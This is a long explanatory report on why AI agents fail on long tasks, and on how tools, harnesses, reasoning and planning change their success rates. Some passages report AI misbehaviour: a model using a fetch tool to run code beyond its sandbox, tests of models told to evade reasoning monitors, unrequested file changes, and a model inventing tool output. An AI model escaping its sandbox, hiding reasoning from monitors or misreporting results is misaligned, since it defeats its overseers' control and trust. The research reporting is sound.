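An agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share *r* of them in time, its error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With 99% step accuracy and nine in ten mistakes repaired, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. To repair a mistake, the agent needs a sign that a step went wrong and a way to reverse it. A programmer's agent gets such a sign when a test fails, but an agent that issues a credit based on the wrong email gets no error message. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat failed actions, but that agents still struggled without clear feedback.

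One mistake can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when the context contained their own earlier ones, although models that reasoned before answering did not. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, from which the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of them. The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors causing further errors, but harder steps in the longer tasks could also explain them. The ten-model average does not fit the formula either, since it rose slightly from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones.

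Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds one parameter, *k*, to the curve:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5<sup>(*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>.

A *k* of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, changing *k* from 1 to 0.6 shortens the tasks it can complete with 80% success from about 5 hours to 2.4 hours, and those it can complete with 99% success from 14 minutes to 50 seconds. It also raises the agent's chance of completing a 32-hour task from 25% to 35%. Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain" because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% length 20 times greater.

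The measured gap between the task lengths at 50% and 80% success also counts against a constant failure rate, which would make the first about three times the second. The ratio was four to six in METR's first paper. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was more than ten, with 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

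None of this shows that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of them can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The agent succeeds on 58% of four-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the agent would succeed on only 34% of eight-hour tasks (58% squared). The failure rate therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

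Running the same agent on the same task several times provides some of the missing information. Zhao, citing another analysis, reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore often means that the agent nearly always solves some tasks of that length and almost never solves others.

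Zhao reanalysed METR's data using the repeated runs, and the main tests found no evidence of a falling rate. In the strictest comparison, they pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older data set and three of five in the newer one. This reading holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task, which Zhao tested separately with a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model showed a larger gap.

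Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Step accuracy therefore depends on the size of the whole job as well as on the model, even when the steps are identical. When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to the level of the short task. This suggests that a company could make long jobs more reliable by dividing them at points where a person or a program can check the result so far.

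### Which predictions can be checked

The theorems about chains of thought concern inputs of unlimited length, so no finite experiment can refute them. Researchers can still check whether models that answer immediately fall further behind those that reason first as serial problems get longer. Lin and Xu's claim is easier to test because a researcher can sample a model many times with and without the tool and compare which problems it solves at least once.

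Researchers can test the compounding formula by measuring accuracy on single steps, multiplying these accuracies together, and comparing the product with the success rate on the whole task. They can test Ord's first model by checking the ratio it predicts between the 80% and 50% lengths, and whether doubling the length squares the success rate. A good fit would still not confirm the mechanism. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that real models came close to the exponential curve on a set of mathematical programming problems, even though many of these problems depend on one correct insight rather than a long chain of error-free steps. Zhao recommends a more direct check, in which benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance.

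Step accuracy, half-life and support describe what a model can do with the tools it has, not what it is permitted to do. An employee who reads each credit carefully before approving it increases the share of mistakes that someone repairs, but the formula does not determine whether the company asks for that review. The formula also treats a task as lost from the first unrepaired mistake, whereas the agent may continue and act on that mistake, as in version (d) of the invoice dispute.

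## Experiments that give a model tools or take them away

The simplest way to find out what a tool contributes is to run one model on the same tasks with and without it. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems, chemistry questions, charts and desktop computers. Some of the tools supply facts that the model lacks, as the warehouse email does in the invoice dispute. Others compute or check something, such as the value of ten missing parts. A few change something outside the conversation, as the credit tool changes the ledger. Tools that supply facts or compute can raise the share of correct answers. Only tools of the last kind expand what an agent can change, and accuracy tests barely measure that difference.

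### Running code on mathematics problems

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with three sets of competition problems. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 each contain 30 problems from an American school contest. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection that a program can grade reliably. One version of the model could run Python while it reasoned, and the other could only write text.

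They measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% on it and a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve the problem at all.

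On Omni-MATH-512, code raised pass@1 from 35.9% to 51.3% and pass@256 from 68.4% to 82.0%. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@1 from 51.8% to 68.4% and pass@256 from 86.7% to 96.7%, a gain of three problems. The version with code led on all three sets at every number of attempts. When each version had 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems were solved only with code and 1.8% only without it.

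The version with code had also gone through extra reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, which the text-only version had not, so some of the gain at a single attempt may come from the training. Training is a weaker explanation for the gap at 256 attempts, because earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that reinforcement learning on text alone raises pass@1 but often makes the model perform worse than the original when both get many attempts.

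The gains were largest on problems with a standard algorithm. The version with code still led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on the problems that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated least suited to computation. Lin and Xu read its answers to see how it used the tool. In one, the model turned a geometry question about polygons into an equation, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 combinations of numbers of sides. In another, it guessed an answer from a simple case, tried other cases numerically and then looked for a proof. Elsewhere it used Python to do long coordinate geometry calculations.

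Lin and Xu trained another version of the model to run code early. It ran its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran 3.3 programs per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 showed no statistically significant change.

### Tools that do not suit the question

Offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy even when the model almost never calls it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, offered Python to three Qwen3 models on a set of hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking made almost no calls in 400 attempts, yet its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%. A smaller reasoning model lost 4 points. The third model, which called the tool about once or twice per attempt, lost almost 12 points.

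One of their examples shows how a check can fail. On a counting problem, the model reasoned its way to 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then ran a single program that repeated its mistaken assumptions instead of testing them. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 88.

Cheng and colleagues could train the models to use Python well, but when they trained a small model only on examples with tool calls, its accuracy without the tool dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs it had no way to run and made up their output. Mixing in examples without tools brought accuracy back to 49.0%, and a later stage of reinforcement learning improved results both with and without the tool. This complicates every comparison in this section, because a model trained to rely on tools may do worse without them than a model that never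 had them, and the gap then overstates what the tools add.

Tools can help a model on one kind of chemistry question and hurt it on another. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) equipped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, with 29 tools, including a compound database, a Python interpreter and programs that predict reactions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

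| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structural notation | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Work backwards from a product to its ingredients | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
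| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

A chemist helped classify the mistakes GPT-4o made with tools. On the specialized tasks, the tools caused over 99% of the mistakes, mostly because prediction programs returned wrong results. On the school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracted the model from the question. They did not test this directly, and the agent's step-by-step prompting also differed from how the models worked alone.

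On the specialized tasks, the scores mostly measure the prediction programs. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue that, as a general rule in their field, performance should be attributed to the complete system unless tests of its components show where the gain came from.

### Current models with and without tools

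AI companies now publish some scores both with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes five such pairs.

| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | 49 problems from recent research papers | 91.3% | 93.9% |
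| Chartography | 100 tasks on specialist charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that reproduces a 3D part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 professional tasks on long documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score is the overlap between the model's part and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. On this test and on Chartography, the tools were a small computer with the image files and standard software, and a function for cropping images. The pictures already contained everything the model needed, so the tools added no new facts. They let the model enlarge a section of a chart and measure it, or inspect the part it had built and correct the code. The same kind of tools made no difference on GDP.pdf, where the model has to read and compare passages and tables.

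The tools for Humanity's Last Exam were web search, a function for fetching pages, and code. The exam's questions are hard to answer with a quick search, which helps explain why the gain was only 4 points. Claude Fable 5 gained 6 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 7, but both started from lower scores without tools. Because the models had search and code together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from looking up facts and how much from computation. A model with web access might also find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, used another model to look for answers taken from such sources, and marked those answers wrong.

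How much a tool adds depends on what the model can already do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, compared with 44.8% for the older Fable 5.1 (slightly above the system card's figure). A tool that doubled Fable 5.1's score could add at most 27 points to Fable 5.2's.

### Desktop agents with extra tools

Unlike the mathematics and chart experiments, which end with an answer, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 361 tasks involve ordinary software such as spreadsheets and code editors. In one condition, the agent looked at the screen and used the mouse and keyboard. In the other, it could also call tools that act on a program directly, and it chose at every step whether to use one. Installing an extension in a code editor, for instance, takes at least four steps on the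 screen and one with a tool.

Jia and colleagues ran each agent three times, with limits of 15 and 50 steps. These are the averages for the 50-step limit. Agent-S2.5 combines OpenAI's o3 with a second model that locates items on the screen.

| Agent | Success, screen only | Success, with tools | Steps, screen only | Steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
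| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

The tools nearly doubled o3's success rate. Pairing o3 with the model that finds items on the screen raised the rate far more, to 47.1% without the extra tools. Adding the tools to that system raised it by only another 2.4 points. This suggests o3's main difficulty was operating the screen, and the tools helped largely by letting it avoid the screen.

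Not every agent benefited. On the 250 tasks where reviewers judged that a tool would save effort, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate fell from 12.3% to 11.7%, and it took eight more steps on average. On the 111 tasks where no tool would save effort, o3's success rate fell from 17.4% to 16.8%. Each drop amounts to a task or two and could be chance. Qwen2.5-VL's extra steps are better evidence of harm, since they appeared in every group of tasks at both limits.

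Offering too many tools did more damage. The harness normally showed the agent only the tools for the program it was using. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, with a limit of 15 steps, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, still about twice the 7.4% it achieved with the screen alone. It called tools less often, probably because their descriptions took up so much of the prompt. Its average number of steps also fell, from 11.4 to 8.8, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agent was more efficient, because the average includes failed tasks and an agent can use fewer steps by giving up early.

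Small differences in these results deserve caution, because listing the tools in random instead of alphabetical order raised Gemini's score from 20.5% to 22.7%, about as much as having the tools raised Agent-S2.5's score. The tools also suited the tasks unusually well, because o3 made 72 of the original candidates by solving tasks from the benchmark itself and packaging its solutions as tools. Reviewers removed those that fitted only one task, but a company's own tools would rarely match its work so closely.

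Most of the tools gave the agents a shorter way to make changes to files and settings that they could already make with the mouse and keyboard. For the same reason, taking away an agent's credit tool may achieve little if the agent still has a browser logged in to the accounting system.

### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness can matter more than adding a tool. The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares the model in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

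GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the harness that preserved its reasoning. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games it solved in both harnesses, the model was 3.66 times faster and used about half as many tokens when its reasoning was preserved. Scores also varied less across reasoning settings in that harness, from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one.

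OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize publishes both figures because the one from the standard harness allows models from different companies to be compared under the same conditions, while the other shows what a customer might get from the model in a harness built for it. The second figure is more relevant to judging risk, and the gap between them supports the EU Code of Practice's rule on testing with an equivalent harness.

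A harness can also divide work among several agents. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on rebuilding programs from their compiled versions and documentation, both as a single agent and in groups. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. An agent that could create its own assistants achieved the highest final score. Both arrangements used more tokens than a single agent to reach a given score. The employee still writes one request in each case, but the agents do more work before there is anything to review.

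The format of the documents can also affect a score. On a test of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when the software company Databricks supplied the pages as images. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the text. The two companies' tests may have differed in other ways, which is a common problem when comparing published scores.

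### What accuracy leaves out

A tool can let an agent do more without raising its test score. Suppose a test asks how much credit the supplier should receive. An agent that can read the warehouse email will answer better than one that can't, and a calculator may help with the arithmetic. Adding a tool that issues the credit wouldn't change the score, but it would let the agent change the company's books. Kumar and colleagues distinguish agents that call chemistry software from systems that run laboratory equipment. With the same software, both could get the same score for predicting reactions, but only the systems that run equipment can mix the chemicals.

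Lin and Xu's theory has the same gap. When they extend it to agents that act in an environment, they treat the environment as another source of information and value an action by what the model learns from the response. Under this approach, reading an invoice and cancelling it count as the same kind of action, since each returns a record.

An agent can sometimes use a tool for more than its intended purpose. Anthropic found in internal testing that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could use outside web services to run its own code beyond the sandbox. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Tools that run code are even more flexible. In a third harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra could run programs, and it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it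 wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

A few benchmarks check what an agent changes. FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks, fails any solution that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is helpful. Fable 5.1's score peaked at 63.6% at a medium reasoning setting and fell at higher ones, where it made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file. Its solutions to the tasks themselves kept improving at those settings, so a test of correctness alone would have recorded only the improvement.

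Comparisons with and without tools can show whether an agent finishes more work correctly, and so whether a person would have to step in less often to repair it. They reveal little about how tools affect the need for permission, because the agents in these tests never ask for it, whichever tools they have. To learn how a tool affects autonomy in use, researchers would have to include the employee in the experiment. They could give one agent the same 60 disputes with and without the credit tool, and record how often the employee checks the warehouse records before a credit goes through and how many wrong credits reach the ledger.

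## Experiments that vary reasoning and planning

Researchers can also keep a model's tools fixed and vary how much it writes before it answers, or how much of the planning it has to do. A model can fail a long task because it chose the wrong steps or because it made a mistake carrying out the right ones, and most tests record only that it failed. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by giving the model the plan.

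### Carrying out a ready-made plan

In one experiment, the model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words give the model its plan and the dictionary gives it the knowledge it needs, so it doesn't have to decide what to do or recall anything from training. The researchers lengthen the task by adding turns or by putting more words in each turn.

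With one word per turn and no reasoning, nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Under the compounding formula, a constant step accuracy of 99% would have kept that chance above 50% until turn 69, but the model's accuracy fell as the task went on.

The fall could be due to the growing length of the conversation or to the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, the large models got worse too, and their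 accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

Reasoning solved the second problem, at least for the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for correct answers instead of continuing a pattern. Another possible explanation is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped a model that did not reason, which gives the second explanation some support.

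Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps completed in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | No more than 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so comparing them gives the cleanest test. All these scores date from 2025 and are weak evidence of current limits. A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, without writing anything, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to need sequential work. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning.

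Adding numbers is unlike the work agents usually do. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them showed a similar pattern, in which one mistake led to the next. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

Newer models still perform worse as jobs get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which each event has to cause the next. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra on its own and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their starting level by 13 stages. Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness declined least. The models had to both plan and execute, so the scores don't distinguish planning failures from execution failures.

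### What models do with reasoning switched off

In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of questions without written reasoning. On 31 of them the answer was a single token, which left the model no room to work anything out on the page. Each question came with an estimate of how long it takes a person. The researchers fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>).

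Here *S* is the success rate corrected for guessing, *t* is the human time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. *T*<sub>50</sub> is the model's 50% time horizon, the question length at which it succeeds half the time.

The questions were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and *b* was 0.28, which makes the curve so flat that the data barely determine where it crosses 50%. The fit put the crossing at 2.5 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. This reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes. Overall, they judged the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

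That judgment depends heavily on the imaginary failures, and nobody has shown that Astra would fail every two-hour question. The 80% horizon depends less on them. It is about 1 minute without the imaginary sets and 1.5 minutes with them, so without written reasoning Astra is reliable only on questions that take a person a minute or so. Astra's 50% horizon also varied widely between skills. It was under a minute on KenKen, a number puzzle, and more than an hour on spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions.

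Written reasoning improves a model's scores more on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Astra scored 89% without reasoning, and OpenAI reports 96% with it. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles, the figures were 55% without reasoning and 95% with it. The true gap on the puzzles is probably wider, because the test without reasoning required only a one-token answer, which is easier to produce than the full grid normally required. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 64% on GPQA Diamond and 1% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra, the newer model, can therefore do much more without written reasoning, though it still needs it for problems with many dependent steps.

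Writing out its reasoning may help a model partly because the extra tokens give it more positions at which to compute, whatever they contain. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 90% when the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the prompt.

This affects oversight, because a person or program that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need.

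### The dispute over planning

For decades, planning researchers have worked with formal problems that consist of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Software can check every step of a proposed plan, so grading needs no human judgment.

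*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turns problems of this kind into a test for language models. A model may have to write a plan, find the most efficient one, check an existing one, or replan after an unexpected change. Some versions replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on similar plans from its training data should do worse.

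Early models were very bad at planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and that disguising the names of actions and objects lowered the results further. They concluded that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, since hard problems need more work than easy ones. They proposed that the model suggest plans and outside software check them.

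The constant-time argument applies to a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem, and the theorems about intermediate steps show why that helps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the first such model, OpenAI's o1-preview, within a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On a disguised version of the problems, it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%.

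In the same tests, o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave it 100 impossible problems, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all the solvable small problems in about a quarter of a second each. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) also paired the o1 models with an outside checker, which improved the results and ensured that any plan the system returned was correct.

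Later reasoning models caught up with conventional planners on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. The models had no tools, and software verified every plan. The conventional planners were LAMA, a standard planning program, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

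| System | Tasks solved | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Memory of similar problems explains only part of Gemini's result. In its reasoning, it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the disguised names, for instance identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle Sokoban. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were disguised. The conventional planners still did better in some domains and typically needed only seconds on a single processor core.

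Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts an earlier version of these results under the name PlanBench. That name makes the tasks seem easier than they were, because PlanBench's commonly used Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of PlanBench problems in four domains without help. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, depending on the domain. Its low scores are more likely due to a difference in reasoning settings or answer format than to a loss of ability, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%.

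Some researchers still see a hard limit on what reasoning can achieve. *SokoBench* (2026) reported in January that reasoning models struggled with Sokoban puzzles consisting of one long, simple corridor. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of task and reported that performance collapsed abruptly once problems passed a certain complexity. It concluded that larger models and longer reasoning would not be enough to prevent this.

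Results from October 2026 are evidence against a general collapse at the lengths those researchers had in mind. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models a four-by-four tray of numbered tiles with one gap. Each model had to write out the whole solution in one response, without tools or feedback. The shortest solution to each puzzle took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model made 960 attempts.

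| Model | Puzzles solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The three strongest models also solved every puzzle in a separate group that needed 50 or 60 moves, but they made far more unnecessary moves. Astra averaged 71 extra moves on these puzzles, and Haiku 4.5 solved only 12% of them. Cheng and Ling chose puzzles whose shortest solution never moves a tile further from its place, so the models might still fail on puzzles that require such moves.

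Wasted moves are harmless in a puzzle, but an agent that credits the wrong invoice before correcting itself may already have notified the supplier.

### Revising the plan

A model can plan the whole solution to a sliding puzzle before making a move, because the puzzle is fully known in advance. But in the disputed invoice case, an agent's next step depends on what the warehouse email contains, so it has to revise its plan as results come in. Whether revision helps depends on where the feedback comes from.

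A model's feedback on its own work is unreliable. Kambhampati and colleagues had GPT-4 color the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, then criticize its own solutions. The criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognize correct colorings and moved on to wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but then the checks used up their context. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

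*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds the same pattern more widely and describes a possible cause. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be deeper and harder for the model to find unaided. If so, self-checking could become less useful as models improve.

Outside feedback works better. La Malfa and colleagues built a system in which a model translates a request into a formal planning language, a conventional planner searches for a solution, and a validator returns a log showing which part, if any, is wrong. The model then revises its translation, for up to four rounds. With GPT-5.4, this raised success on the four PlanBench domains from 7–49% to 90–100%. The accounts department could give its agent similar feedback with a check that compares each credit with the delivery record.

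People are another source of feedback, and developers are changing how agents ask for it. According to OpenAI, Astra can ask the user a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. The agent is therefore idle less often, but the model must judge which decisions are consequential unless the harness enforces a list.

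### Notes and searchable history

A plan for a long task has to be kept as text outside the model. However, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that keeping all of a model's earlier output in the context window can lower its accuracy, even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. The paper proposes summarizing the earlier work and training the model to continue as it would have from a short context.

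Sinha and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns. Models lasted longer when they saw fewer turns. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But the model would no longer see anything stated only at the start, such as the employee's instruction to ask before issuing a credit.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) studied what happens when a harness adds text to help the model. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it had to copy a code, add two numbers, flag the record if it had seen it before and keep a running count. Without added text, the count was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run.

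Useful text could also cause errors. Listing the codes already seen reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but again caused counting errors in every run. Repeating the rules before each record led to errors in spotting duplicates within 25 steps in every run. Many harnesses similarly reload standing rules, though usually not at every step. Serval's small model may also be far more easily confused than current models.

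A short, exact note worked much better. Serval changed the count in the model's history to a number 10 too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a one-line reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs. The experimenter's software supplied the reminder, so this shows that a correct note helps, but not whether a model would write one. An agent that wrongly records "warehouse shipped 40" would presumably carry that mistake forward just as reliably. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tries to address this by auditing each change to the agent's record of the task, including what it has done and found.

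In OpenAI's Codex, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing the work into a summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes left out. It could recover the employee's instruction about credits this way, provided it searches for it. OpenAI has published no comparison of this feature with ordinary summaries, so the best controlled evidence that memory matters for a current model is still the ARC-AGI-3 comparison of Astra in two harnesses.

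### Giving parts of the work to other agents

Delegation is another way to keep each context short. A lead agent divides the task, and each helper starts with only the text it needs. *LEAD* (2026) concludes from experiments on algorithmic puzzles that models need such division to carry out long tasks stably. Similarly, Zhao found that errors fell when the second half of a calculation became a separate task.

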